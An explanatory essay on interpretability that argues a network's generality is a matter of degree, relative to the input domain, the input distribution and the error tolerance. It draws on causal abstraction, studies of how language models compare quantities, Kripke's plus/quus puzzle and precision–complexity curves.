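# How general is a learned ability? Generality as a matter of degree, relative to the inputs and the errors allowed

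## General algorithms, collections of heuristics, and the proposal that they differ by degree

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the steps the network follows, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover them from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, describes one common view, that networks learn parameters that implement algorithms and that different parts of a network carry out different steps.

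A network that answers correctly may have learned one procedure that works in every case, or a large stock of facts and shortcuts that happen to cover the cases anyone has tried. The difference matters to anyone who plans to use the network on new inputs, but researchers have no agreed way to tell which it has learned. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field looks for a succinct algorithmic process behind a model's decisions on a task, yet has "no precise notion of a valid interpretation". One proposal is that the difference is a matter of degree, and that how general a network's ability is depends on which inputs one considers and how many mistakes one accepts.

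### Two ways to add

Most schoolchildren learn to add by the column method. They write one number above the other, add the digits in each column from right to left, and carry a one whenever a column reaches ten. The same steps work for 3 + 4 and for two forty-digit numbers. The method is a general algorithm, meaning a single procedure that gives the right answer for every input in a stated domain, here all pairs of whole numbers.

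Now imagine a child who never learned to carry. She remembers some sums outright, such as 25 + 25 = 50. For the rest, she adds each column separately and drops any carry. This gives her the right answer for 42 + 35, which is 77, but for 47 + 35 she gets 72 instead of 82. Her column rule is a heuristic, meaning a rule that gives the right answer on only part of the domain. A remembered sum is the narrowest sort of heuristic because it works for only one pair of numbers.

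On a worksheet without carrying, the two children give the same answers. If the second child also memorizes all one hundred sums of two single digits, no worksheet of single-digit sums will distinguish them. A set of answers shows only what a procedure does on those inputs, and many procedures would produce the same set. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, because one can always add useless steps.

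### Three kinds of test

The simplest way to find out how far a network's correct behaviour extends is to test it on kinds of input it did not meet in training, such as longer numbers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes an example from psychology. Kosinski gave the language model GPT-3 standard puzzles about what a person with a false belief will do, and it scored about as well as nine-year-old children. When Ullman altered the puzzles slightly, keeping the inference they required, the scores of language models fell considerably. Such a drop shows that whatever the model learned does not extend to the altered puzzles. A good score would have shown less, since right answers are weak evidence about the mechanism behind them. Millière and Buckner add that errors are imperfect evidence too. For example, a person who knows the column method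 still makes mistakes when tired.

To find out whether a network follows the steps of a particular algorithm, researchers have to intervene on its internal states. They first write the algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. For the sum X + Y + Z, one such model computes an intermediate value P = X + Y and then outputs P + Z. Researchers then pick a place in the network that might hold P, record its state while the network processes one input, and substitute that state while the network processes another. This is called an interchange intervention. Suppose the recorded state comes from 5 + 1 + 7 and the network is now working on 2 + 3 + 4. If the place holds P, the output should change from 9 to 10, because the network is now adding 6 and 4. The share of these swaps after which the network gives the output the causal model predicts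 is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. If the causal model matches the network's behaviour under all the corresponding interventions, it is a causal abstraction of the network, and researchers can treat it as a faithful account of the network.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of a network that takes two true-or-false values and answers correctly on all four possible inputs. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and the causal model has two intermediate variables, so there are 32 possible swaps. Six of them give an output that the causal model does not predict, for an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25%. The network therefore does not run the proposed algorithm, even though it answers every possible input correctly. However, a low score does not show that no algorithm is present, because the researchers may have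 tested the wrong one or looked in the wrong place. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) discusses a network trained to judge whether two pairs of shapes have the same relation, both equal or both unequal. How it does so cannot be seen by inspecting its weights. A search procedure found a rotation of the network's internal coordinates under which it matches the obvious algorithm, which compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the results.

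Ablation is a cruder test, in which researchers remove or overwrite part of a network and see whether its behaviour changes. If the network uses a single procedure for every input, damaging one step should cause errors everywhere, whereas damaging one heuristic in a collection should cause errors only on the inputs it handled. This difference is often less clear in real networks. Millière and Buckner point out that a single neuron usually helps represent several things, so the effects of removing it spread. Duplication can instead hide the effects of damage. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), a study of small networks trained on one arithmetic task, found that some of them run several copies of an algorithm in parallel, and such a network could lose one copy and still answer correctly. The three tests measure different things, so they can disagree about the same network, as studies of arithmetic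 in language models have shown.

### The two-way view

People often discuss these results as if a network must either have learned the algorithm or be relying on heuristics and memory. The strongest sceptical version of this view is that large language models are giant lookup tables. Millière and Buckner argue against that claim with an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on modular addition, in which totals wrap round to zero when they reach a fixed number, as on a clock face. The small networks first memorized the sums in their training data and did badly on all others. They then gradually built a mechanism that turns each number into a rotation and combines the rotations. Finally, the memorized material faded, and accuracy on unseen sums rose abruptly to match accuracy on the training sums.

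This is good evidence that networks can reach both ends of the range, but it fits poorly with the two-way view. In the middle of training, a single network held both memorized answers and a working part of the rotation mechanism, while its scores on unseen sums stayed low. The question of which one it "had" at that point is incomplete. Successful networks also don't all have to learn the same algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that networks trained on modular addition sometimes learn the rotation method, which the paper calls the Clock, and sometimes other procedures, including one called the Pizza.

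### The graded proposal

The proposal that the difference is one of degree supplies the missing piece. It makes the verdict depend on four things:

- **f**, the task function: the correct output for each input, against which one judges the network.
- **X**, the domain: the set of inputs that the task covers.
- **D**, the input distribution: the weight each input in X carries when one averages results.
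- **ε**, the error tolerance: the largest share of inputs, weighted by D, on which a procedure may be wrong and still count as doing the task.

A procedure *g* does the task within tolerance ε if the probability that *g*(x) ≠ *f*(x), for an input x drawn from D, is at most ε. A general algorithm in the textbook sense is the strict case, where ε is zero and D gives every input in X a nonzero probability. Outside that case, the claim "this network has a general algorithm for addition" is incomplete unless it specifies D and ε.

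How often the child who cannot carry is right depends on X and D, even though her rule stays the same. Let X be all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, with equal weight on each pair. Her rule works whenever the two units digits add up to nine or less, which happens for 55 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so she is right 55% of the time. With numbers up to 999, the digits in both the units and tens columns must add up to nine or less, and she is right on about 30% of sums. With ten-digit numbers, she is right on less than half of one percent. On the worksheet without carrying, she is right on 100%. The tolerance also matters. An adult who uses the column method but slips once in two hundred sums fails at ε = 0 and passes at ε = 0.01.

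Error rates alone cannot distinguish a general algorithm from a lookup table. A printed table of all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 makes no mistakes on that domain, but few people would say that it contains the column method. Separating the two also requires a measure of coverage, the share of the domain, weighted by D, that something accounts for. Coverage has to be specified as that of training data, which cover the inputs that appear in them, of behaviour, which covers the inputs the network gets right, or of a mechanism, which covers the inputs whose answers it produces. The column method is one mechanism that covers the whole domain, while each entry in the table covers one ten-thousandth of it. The no-carry rule with a few hundred memorized corrections lies in between, and on the graded view so do most trained networks. A serious objection is that the table and the method may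 still differ in kind, but assessing it requires these measurements first.

### Who has argued for which part

We found no work that defends the whole proposal. We reconstructed it by combining parts from authors with different aims.

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (Sodium, 2024), a pseudonymous post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the boldest claim for heuristics. It defines a heuristic more narrowly than most, as "a local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data. One example is a function that responds to the name Michael Jordan by recording that he is a professional basketball player. Each layer of a network contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. On this account, networks generalize when they combine heuristics in ways that the training data never showed. The hypothesis allows that networks search or plan, but holds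 that the searching and planning consist of heuristics.

One of Sodium's main examples is OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which researchers found a representation of the board inside the network and edited it, and the predicted moves changed to match. Millière and Buckner take this as tentative evidence of a model of the game world. Sodium cites work that describes the same network as a bag of heuristics, but grants that one might prefer to say it has learned a world model and leave the implementation aside. Both descriptions can be true of the same network. Even the column method of addition, the standard example of an algorithm, combines a lookup table of one hundred memorized single-digit sums with a rule for carrying.

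That flexibility is also the hypothesis's weakness. In *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, Sodium concedes that almost anything can be broken down into heuristics if the bag is large enough, which makes some versions of the claim unfalsifiable. Sodium then relies on a prediction that people will be able to understand the breakdown, but this does not follow from the rest of the hypothesis. A computer as a whole is not easy to understand, even though each of its logic gates is. The hypothesis also sets no limit on how many heuristics one may use and no standard for how well they must perform.

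In *The generalization phase diagram*, Dmitry Vaintrob starts from the usual notion of memorization, in which a network does perfectly on its training examples and no better than chance on others, like a child who knows the multiplication table and cannot multiply anything outside it. He finds this too coarse. French has regular verbs, which follow a rule, and irregular ones, which a learner must memorize one by one. Large training and test sets of French text contain both in about the same proportions, so comparing training and test scores cannot show that the rule is more general than the exceptions. Vaintrob instead compares how much each piece of a program adds to its size with how much it improves accuracy. A programmer short of memory would keep the rule for regular verbs and drop the exceptions.

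This gives an ordering with many positions. In *The memorization generalization spectrum and learning*, Vaintrob ranks a network's component circuits by this kind of efficiency. In *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, he applies the idea to modular addition, where some circuits each memorize one sum and others help with every sum. The results of experiments he ran with Nina Panickssery closely matched the predicted efficiencies. He acknowledges that the picture is simplified, since real networks rarely divide into separate circuits. His main contribution to the graded proposal is his insistence that, on realistic tasks, any statement about how complex a solution must be should specify the largest error that still counts as solving the task. He plots the required complexity against this error as a curve. His work covers f, D and ε, but not swaps or ablations.

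Causal abstraction can also be a matter of degree. Geiger and colleagues call the exact relation "all-or-nothing" and offer a graded version for practical use. It requires choosing a distribution over interventions, a measure of how far the two models' results differ, a way of summarizing the differences, and a cutoff. IIA is the special case that counts matching outputs and takes the average, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls it "a graded measure of abstraction". *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the largest difference instead of the average, so a large difference on one intervention is enough to give a poor score. Geiger and colleagues think the right measure depends on the situation, and that safety might require a perfectly faithful account on some domains of input and a looser one elsewhere. Pîslar and colleagues count how many inputs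 a causal model explains at a given level of faithfulness.

This comes close to the graded proposal, but IIA measures how well a description fits a network, and a description of a bad rule can fit perfectly. For example, a causal model of adding without carrying would score 100% on a network that adds like the second child. One therefore needs to judge both how closely the network follows a procedure, measured over a distribution of swaps, and how much of the task that procedure gets right, measured over a distribution of inputs.

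The order of these choices matters. An investigator should first define the domain and its distribution, because coverage is a share of that domain, and then set the error tolerance before anyone has seen the scores. It makes sense to measure coverage, from behaviour and from mechanism, and to compare tests that disagree, only after these choices are fixed. An investigator who measures coverage first can shrink the domain until the no-carry rule counts as general, or widen it until the most careful human adder fails.

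## Choosing the task domain and the distribution of inputs

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models decide which of two quantities is larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. It formally defines a heuristic as a decision rule that disagrees with the correct rule on at least one pair of quantities in the full domain, so whether a rule counts as a heuristic depends on the domain. This formal definition refers only to the task, not to the inside of any network. Nikankin and colleagues, whose study of arithmetic this work builds on, instead identified heuristics by looking at what individual neurons do.

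The same rule can be exact on a small domain and a heuristic on a larger one. For example, the rule "the length with the larger number is longer" never fails when both lengths are in centimetres. Once the domain also includes metres, the rule wrongly picks 110 cm over 1.2 m. A network that had learned only this rule would have a general algorithm for comparing lengths in centimetres, but only a heuristic for comparing lengths in general.

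The numeral heuristic's accuracy depends on the input distribution. Suppose the numerals range from 0.001 to 10,000, as in the study, with each tenfold step equally likely, and the units are millimetres, centimetres, metres and kilometres. If the two units always match, the heuristic is always right. If they always differ, and each pairing is equally common, it is right two times in three. Its accuracy is lowest for millimetres against kilometres, at 51%, because the units nearly always determine which length is greater. If all sixteen combinations of a left and a right unit are equally common, it is right three times in four. By the definition alone, a rule that fails on one pair in a million is as much a heuristic as this one, so distinguishing them requires an error tolerance.

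### How language models compare quantities

Sasaki and colleagues tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Five were base models, which are trained only to continue text, and two were trained further to follow instructions. The researchers used five domains: metric lengths, imperial lengths, metric masses, and two that mixed metric and imperial units.

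To measure how hard a comparison is, they use what they call the quantity margin. For a left quantity with numeral *r*₁ and unit *u*₁, and a right quantity with numeral *r*₂ and unit *u*₂, it is

log *r*₁ − log *r*₂ + log *s*(*u*₁) − log *s*(*u*₂),

where *s*(*u*) is the size of a unit relative to a base unit such as the metre. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the two quantities. It is positive when the left one is larger and close to zero when they are nearly equal. For 110 cm against 1.2 m it is about −0.04.

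Accuracy depended heavily on the ratio between the two quantities. In one set of results, the model was always right when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but only 75 to 79% of the time when they were within a factor of about 1.6. A tester who happened to write only easy questions would conclude that the model had mastered units. How the model is run also matters. These figures are for immediate answers, but a version of Qwen3 that reasons in writing first often converted the units explicitly. Given 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and then chose correctly.

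To find out what drove the immediate answers, Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple regressions to the models' preferences. A model's preference is the gap between the log-probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. They fitted each regression on 20,000 comparisons and tested it on 5,000 others. The score, R², is the share of the variation in preferences that the regression predicts. A perfect regression scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores about 0.

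For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, the quantity margin, which determines the correct answer, had an R² of 0.690 on all test examples but only 0.022 on close pairs, those with margins between −0.2 and 0.2. Two much cruder cues, which side has the larger numeral and which side has the larger unit, together had an R² of 0.817 on all examples and 0.763 on close pairs, even though neither includes the size of the difference. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the model weighs partial cues against each other. It does well when the cues agree but often goes wrong when they conflict, as they do for 110 cm and 1.2 m.

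The drop from 0.690 to 0.022 looks like strong evidence for this, but it is weaker than it looks. R² depends on how widely the predictor varies in the test set. Shalizi (2012), in *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed*, gives the formula for a straight-line relationship with slope *b*, where the predictor has variance *v* and the noise has variance *s*:

R² = *b*²*v* / (*b*²*v* + *s*).

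If *v* shrinks while everything else stays the same, R² falls towards zero, even though the relationship is as strong as before. For R² to fall from 0.690 to 0.022 in this way, the variance of the margin would have to shrink about 99-fold, and its standard deviation about tenfold. Margins evenly spread between −0.2 and 0.2 have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a standard deviation of about 1.15 in the full test set would be enough to produce the whole drop. That is a modest spread for a test in which one length can be millions of times another. The drop alone is no reason to think that the model stops using the margin on close pairs.

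The score of 0.763 for the crude cues is better evidence, because it comes from the same close pairs. Even this comparison favours the cues somewhat, since choosing pairs with small margins limits how much the margin can vary but not how much the cues can. But a network that only converted the units and compared the results would not favour the side with the larger numeral or the larger unit, and Qwen3-4B-Base evidently favours one or the other. The cues still scored higher when Sasaki and colleagues replaced the straight-line regressions with small neural networks. On close pairs, the margin alone scored 0.356, against 0.736 for the numeral and unit differences. The margin's rise from 0.022 to 0.356 suggests that the model does represent, to some extent, which of two close quantities is larger.

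The results also depend on which units are in the domain. The table gives R² for Qwen3-4B-Base in all five.

| Units in the domain | Margin, all pairs | Margin, close pairs | Two crude cues, all pairs | Two crude cues, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric length | 0.690 | 0.022 | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Imperial length | 0.647 | 0.021 | 0.810 | 0.710 |
| Metric mass | 0.512 | 0.016 | 0.724 | 0.723 |
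| Metric and imperial mass | 0.675 | 0.010 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| Metric and imperial length | 0.777 | −0.057 | 0.703 | −0.060 |

Sasaki and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across unit systems, but the last row is an exception. When the domain mixes metric and imperial lengths, the margin predicts the model's preferences better than the two crude cues do over all pairs, and on close pairs both do worse than guessing the average. This may be partly because a metre is only 9% longer than a yard, so knowing which unit is larger helps little. A regression with the full set of heuristic cues, including the identity of every unit, still scores 0.636 on close pairs in this domain. A bag of heuristics can therefore describe the model here too, but it needs many more heuristics.

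Sasaki and colleagues also ran interchange interventions on Qwen3-4B-Base. They searched the model's internal state for one part that holds the difference between the numerals and another that holds the difference between the units. When they swapped these parts between comparisons, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), averaged over three layers, was 0.891, where chance is 0.5. A rival causal model, which puts both quantities on a common scale before comparing them, scored 0.808.

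These interventions are good evidence about the route the network takes, but they do not show whether it uses a heuristic or an exact method. To predict the answer after a swap, the better-scoring causal model adds the full numeral difference to the full unit difference and checks whether the sum is positive. That sum is the quantity margin, which is not a heuristic by the study's own definition. A network that followed this causal model perfectly would compare every pair correctly without converting anything. The evidence for heuristics therefore comes from the errors and the regressions. Sasaki and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out exact computation, and add that a single model may contain both exact and heuristic methods.

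### Changing the weights

Testing only close pairs is one way of changing the input distribution while the network stays the same. An invented example shows how much such a change can matter. Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of common inputs, which make up 99% of the distribution, and on 90% of the rare inputs that make up the rest. Its overall error is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0189,

or about 1.9%. If the two groups have equal weight instead, its error is 45.5%. A much smaller change can also reverse a verdict. An investigator who tolerates an error of 5% would pass the network on the original distribution and fail it once rare inputs made up more than about 4.5% of the total.

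Both figures are correct. A user would experience the 1.9% if real inputs arrived in the original proportions. The 45.5% is more informative for judging whether the network has a procedure that handles both kinds of input, because the common kind does not dominate that figure.

If we know how the weights have changed, we can calculate the error under a new distribution D′ from errors recorded under the old distribution D. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the method, which is to multiply each error by the density ratio D′(x)/D(x), the input's new weight divided by its old weight, and then average under D. In the example, the ratio is 0.5/0.01 = 50 for rare inputs and 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.505 for common ones. Multiplying the two parts of the original error by these ratios gives 0.505 × 0.0099 + 50 × 0.009 ≈ 0.455, as before.

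Often an investigator knows only that no input has become more than *w* times as likely. This still gives an upper limit:

error under D′ ≤ *w* × error under D.

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) derives this bound, on the condition that D gives some weight to everything that D′ does. In the example, the bound is 50 × 1.89% = 94.5%, about twice the true figure of 45.5%, because it counts every error as if it fell on the inputs that gained the most weight.

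The bound is useless once *w* times the old error reaches 100%, since no error rate can be higher. For an old error of 1.9%, this happens when *w* is about 53. The bound also fails if D′ includes inputs to which D gave no weight, because the ratio is then infinite. This is usually the case when someone tests a network on short sums to learn how it does on long ones. For example, a perfect score on sums of up to five digits puts no limit on the error for six-digit sums.

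*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that no quantity of correctly labelled examples from the old distribution can make up for having no sample of inputs from the new one. It also describes examples by Ben-David and colleagues in which the best classifier for the old distribution fails completely on the new one, even though the correct answer to each input stays the same and the two distributions differ little by a standard measure. A general resemblance between old and new inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work on the new ones.

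A procedure that is right on every input in X has an error rate of zero under every distribution D. The choice of D therefore affects how general we judge a procedure to be only if it is wrong somewhere in X, as most trained networks are on most sizable tasks.

### Plus, quus and the choice of task function

Counting errors also requires a task function, f. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an argument that a person's behaviour cannot settle the choice of f, even for addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains the argument with the example of someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.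 If so, she should have answered 5. Her earlier answers fit both functions equally well. Testing her on larger numbers does not help, because the sceptic can move the threshold beyond the largest number anyone has tried.

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about the person makes it true that the person meant plus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke did not endorse the argument but offered it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

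Someone testing a network can stipulate that f is addition, which makes 5 a wrong answer to 68 + 57, without supposing that the network means anything by a plus sign. But a finite set of answers cannot establish that the network computes f on untested inputs. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue that the usual tests of language models face this problem, since testing on harder or longer inputs only adds more cases to a finite record. They therefore use tasks whose correct answers they can specify independently of any model, and look at what happens as they extend the domain.

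Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero. Barman and colleagues take such results as evidence that the models have not mastered the repeated application of a rule. But part of the decline would be expected even if a model followed the rule and occasionally slipped. A 35-digit sum has seven times as many steps as a five-digit sum, so a model that makes independent slips at a constant rate and gets 90% of five-digit sums right should get 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of 35-digit sums right. That is not far above Qwen3-32B's result. The same calculation for Llama gives 25%, so its fall to zero needs another explanation. Occasional slips don't fully explain Qwen3-32B's results either. Only 24 of its 90 correct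 five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps, so it must often have reached the right sum some other way.

One popular reply to Kripke's sceptic, which bears on how to choose f, appeals to dispositions, meaning what a person would answer if asked. Her dispositions cover many sums that nobody has ever put to her, but not all sums, since some numbers are too long for any human brain to take in. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never get there, and that a person's dispositions might similarly extend to numbers she can never take in. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would still be the same sort of glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe.

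A network also has a limit on the length of its input. If the domain X includes only inputs that the network can accept, and the network always gives the same output to the same input, then its outputs determine exactly one function on X, whether or not anyone has checked them all. Restricting the domain removes the problem of numbers that are too large, but the claim then covers only a finite set of sums.

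It does not remove the other main objection to dispositions, which concerns mistakes. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the example of a man who systematically answers 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine which function he is computing, he has made no mistake, because he is correctly computing addition without carrying. The same goes for the child who never learned to carry. To say that either of them is wrong, an investigator has to take f from somewhere other than their answers.

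We can take f from other people. In the solution Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, a community's practice of correcting its members decides which answers count as right. This works well for addition, since mathematicians agree on how to add forty-digit numbers. But Barman and colleagues point out that a model is tested against a fixed set of past judgements, whereas a speaker is among people who will go on correcting her. The practice also determines only which answers are right, not whether a network will give them.

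The philosopher David Lewis argued that addition is a more natural candidate than quaddition because someone who adds large numbers is continuing in the same way as before. He wrote that "quadding is worse by a disjunction". Many investigators would agree that if a network has added correctly so far, it is more likely to be adding than quadding. However, Boghossian doubts that Lewis's idea of a natural property, developed for things like electric charge, extends to mathematical functions.

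For some tasks, a precise condition can replace this intuition. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) studies functions that rearrange lists. Suppose we know only that a function turns [2, 3] into [3, 2]. It might reverse every list, or, like quus, it might reverse lists of two items and leave longer ones alone. Now add two requirements. Replacing the items with others must not affect how the function rearranges them, and removing some items before applying the function must give the same result as removing them afterwards. These requirements determine what the function does to [2, 4, 3]. Removing the 4 leaves [2, 3], which becomes [3, 2], so 3 must come before 2 in the answer. In the same way, removing the 2 shows that 3 must come before 4, and removing the 3 shows that 4 must come before 2. The answer must therefore be [3, 4, 2]. Under these requirements, a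 single example with two items determines the function on lists of every length.

This helps because the investigator can state the requirements openly and others can dispute them. However, Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could raise the same doubts about the symmetries themselves. A network that has satisfied these symmetries on every list so far might violate them on the next.

### Domains drawn around the successes

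The freedom to choose *X* and *f* is easy to abuse. Let *g* be the function that a network computes, and let *X* contain only the inputs on which *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*). The network then makes no errors on *X*, under any distribution and at any tolerance. Every network is fully general in this sense on the inputs it gets right, even an untrained one that is occasionally right by luck. Keeping *X* fixed and redefining *f* as *g* also removes every error.

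The claim that a network has an ability on all the inputs it gets right is true but useless. People want to know how general an ability is so that they can predict how the network will do on the next input. Nobody can tell whether that input is one the network gets right without already having the correct answer and comparing it with the network's.

A similar difficulty arises in the debate about Kripke. Jared Warren proposed that a person means addition if she reliably answers with the sum in normal situations, when she is not, for example, drunk or exhausted. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* objects that she could fit any ordinary description of this kind and still mean some quus-like function and be answering incorrectly, even while clear-headed. Ruling this out apparently requires adding that she means addition in normal situations, which is what the proposal was supposed to explain. A domain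 of inputs "on which the network works normally" is circular in the same way if the only test of working normally is that the answers are right.

A domain can be small without being gerrymandered. "Sums that need no carrying" contains every sum that the second child gets right by her rule, but a teacher can pick out such sums without knowing anything about her. "Pairs of quantities in the same unit" is a reasonable domain for the same reason. A limit on size, such as the largest graph that a network has to handle, can be reasonable too. Users can rely on claims about these domains to decide in advance when to trust the procedure. The claims become misleading if someone drops the qualification and reports only that the child can add.

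In practice, gerrymandering is usually less blatant. An investigator may discard questions as unfair after seeing which ones the model failed, or report only the wording that worked best. Sasaki and colleagues found that accuracy varied with the wording of the question and with whether they wrote "cm" or "centimeter", so even these small choices belong in the description of the domain.

Fixing the domain and the distribution before testing is the most obvious safeguard, but it is less effective when earlier results are known, as they are for most popular tasks. Sasaki and colleagues chose their set of close pairs after finding that accuracy dropped there. That was a sensible way to study errors, and they described the set purely in terms of the quantities, but the set would be a poor basis for estimating how often the models go wrong in ordinary use. A domain fixed in advance can also still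 be a poor choice, for example because the test is far too easy.

Another safeguard is to describe the domain without mentioning the model's successes, but a description with enough exceptions and special clauses can still be fitted to them. "Pairs of numbers below 57" is harmless, but a list of forty such ranges would be suspicious. As in the dispute about naturalness, there is no agreed point at which a description becomes too contrived. A practical check is to have someone who has not seen the model's answers write new inputs that fit the description. If the model does well on those too, the description has at least some predictive value. This check does not show whether the new inputs resemble the training data.

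Reporting results for several distributions makes the choice of any one of them less important. The simplest way to do this is to give the error for each group of inputs. In the invented example, readers who know that the error is 1% for common inputs and 90% for rare ones can calculate the average for whatever mixture they expect, and 90% is the worst case over the two groups. This works only for groups the investigator has thought to separate. If she had never noticed that the rare inputs were different, she would have reported only the 1.9% average.

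Dividing the inputs more finely makes such a group harder to miss. But if each input is its own group, a single mistake makes the worst group's error rate 100%, which amounts to allowing no errors. Long before that point, the groups become too small for their error rates to be measured precisely. Barman and colleagues used 20 problems for each number of dimensions in one of their geometry tests. Even a perfect score on 20 problems is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of almost 14%.

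## Setting the error tolerance

After fixing the domain and the distribution, an investigator has to decide how many mistakes to accept. This choice determines which procedures count as doing the task, and often how large the simplest one must be.

Computer scientists who study average-case complexity, which is about how hard problems are on typical inputs instead of the worst ones, build this choice into their definitions. For them a problem consists of the correct answers *f* together with a distribution D. A heuristic algorithm *A* with error δ is one for which

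Pr[*A*(x) ≠ *f*(x)] ≤ δ, for x drawn from D.

This is the condition for doing a task within tolerance ε, with δ in place of ε. It is more permissive than the definition in Sasaki and colleagues' study of quantities, which requires a heuristic to fail somewhere in the domain. Here an exact algorithm also qualifies, with δ = 0. The standard for an *errorless* heuristic is stricter. It may output a failure symbol on a share δ of inputs, but it may never give a wrong answer. A user would much prefer a program that declines 1% of questions to one that gets 1% wrong without warning.

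A loose tolerance can admit programs that do nothing useful. For example, if a coin flip decides whether each pair of nodes in a large graph has a link, more than 99% of graphs with *n* nodes contain a group of log *n* nodes that are all linked to one another. A program that answers "yes" to every graph is therefore right more than 99% of the time, and at a tolerance of ε = 0.01 it counts as detecting such groups. The tolerance should at least be smaller than the lowest error a program can achieve by giving the same answer to every input.

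The same field also treats the tolerance δ as adjustable. A heuristic scheme receives δ as an extra input, and its running time may grow no faster than a polynomial in *n*/δ, where *n* is the length of the input. Greater accuracy then takes more time. A trained network does roughly the same amount of work on every input of a given length, so for networks it is more natural to ask how much larger the network must be to reach greater accuracy.

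### The precision–complexity curve

Vaintrob's precision–complexity curve, defined in *The generalization phase diagram*, gives the size of the smallest program whose error on a task is at most ε, for each value of ε. The size never increases as ε grows, because any program that is within 1% of perfect is also within 5%. Information theorists study such trade-offs in rate-distortion theory. They usually look for the fewest bits needed to store a signal, such as a photograph, if the copy may differ from the original by a given amount. Vaintrob's version replaces the signal with a task.

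He illustrates the curve with an artificial task. The inputs are strings of ten letters from an alphabet of *n* letters, all equally likely. The answer is 1 if the string begins with an exceptional prefix, and 0 otherwise. With *n* = 100, the exceptional prefixes are one single-letter string, 100 two-letter strings, 10,000 three-letter strings and so on, chosen at random so that none begins with a shorter one. Level *k* consists of the *n*^(*k*−1) prefixes of length *k*. Each covers a share *n*^(−*k*) of all inputs, so every level covers 1/*n* of them, or 1% when *n* = 100.

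| Levels the program stores | Number of prefixes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None (always answers 0) | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 and 2 | 101 | 8% |
| 1 to 3 | 10,101 | 7% |
| 1 to 5 | about 101 million | 5% |
| 1 to 9 | about 10 million billion | 1% |
| All ten | about a billion billion | 0% |

Each level removes the same 1% of error and costs 100 times as much as the level before. Tolerances of 8% and 7% sound nearly the same, but the second requires a program about 100 times as large. Intermediate programs exist too. One that stores half of the three-letter prefixes has an error of 7.5%, so the curve bends at each level instead of dropping in a single step. (Whether such bends separate real kinds of procedure is a further question.)

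Saying that a network has learned this task could mean, at ε = 0.09, that it has learned to check for a single letter, but at ε = 0 it would mean that the network stores more exceptions than any computer could hold.

Vaintrob thinks a tolerance of zero is rarely feasible for the tasks people give to neural networks. Deciding without error whether a picture shows a cat would depend on endless details of the world, and no program of realistic size could include them all. He also doubts that real tasks have a curve of exactly this shape. Word frequencies suggest that the number of exceptions in text follows a power law. If so, each halving of the error would multiply the program's size by roughly the same factor.

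### Circuit efficiency and tempering

Nobody can compute this curve for a realistic task, because finding the smallest adequate program is in general NP-hard, and no known method does it in reasonable time for large cases. Vaintrob's approximation ranks a program's circuits by efficiency, which is the reduction in error divided by the space the circuit takes. In the prefix task, every prefix takes about the same space to store, so the efficiency is about 1/100 for a level-1 prefix, 1/10,000 for level 2 and 1/1,000,000 for level 3. A programmer who fills the available space with the most efficient circuits first will follow the curve.

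In later posts he replaces the size of a circuit with its rarity. If a share e^(−*m*) of all possible parameter settings contains a circuit, its complexity is *m*. He also measures improvement by a logarithm of the error instead of the share of correct answers. The learning coefficient is then the complexity a network needs for each unit of improvement, which is the inverse of efficiency. The term comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Memorized facts have higher learning coefficients than general rules.

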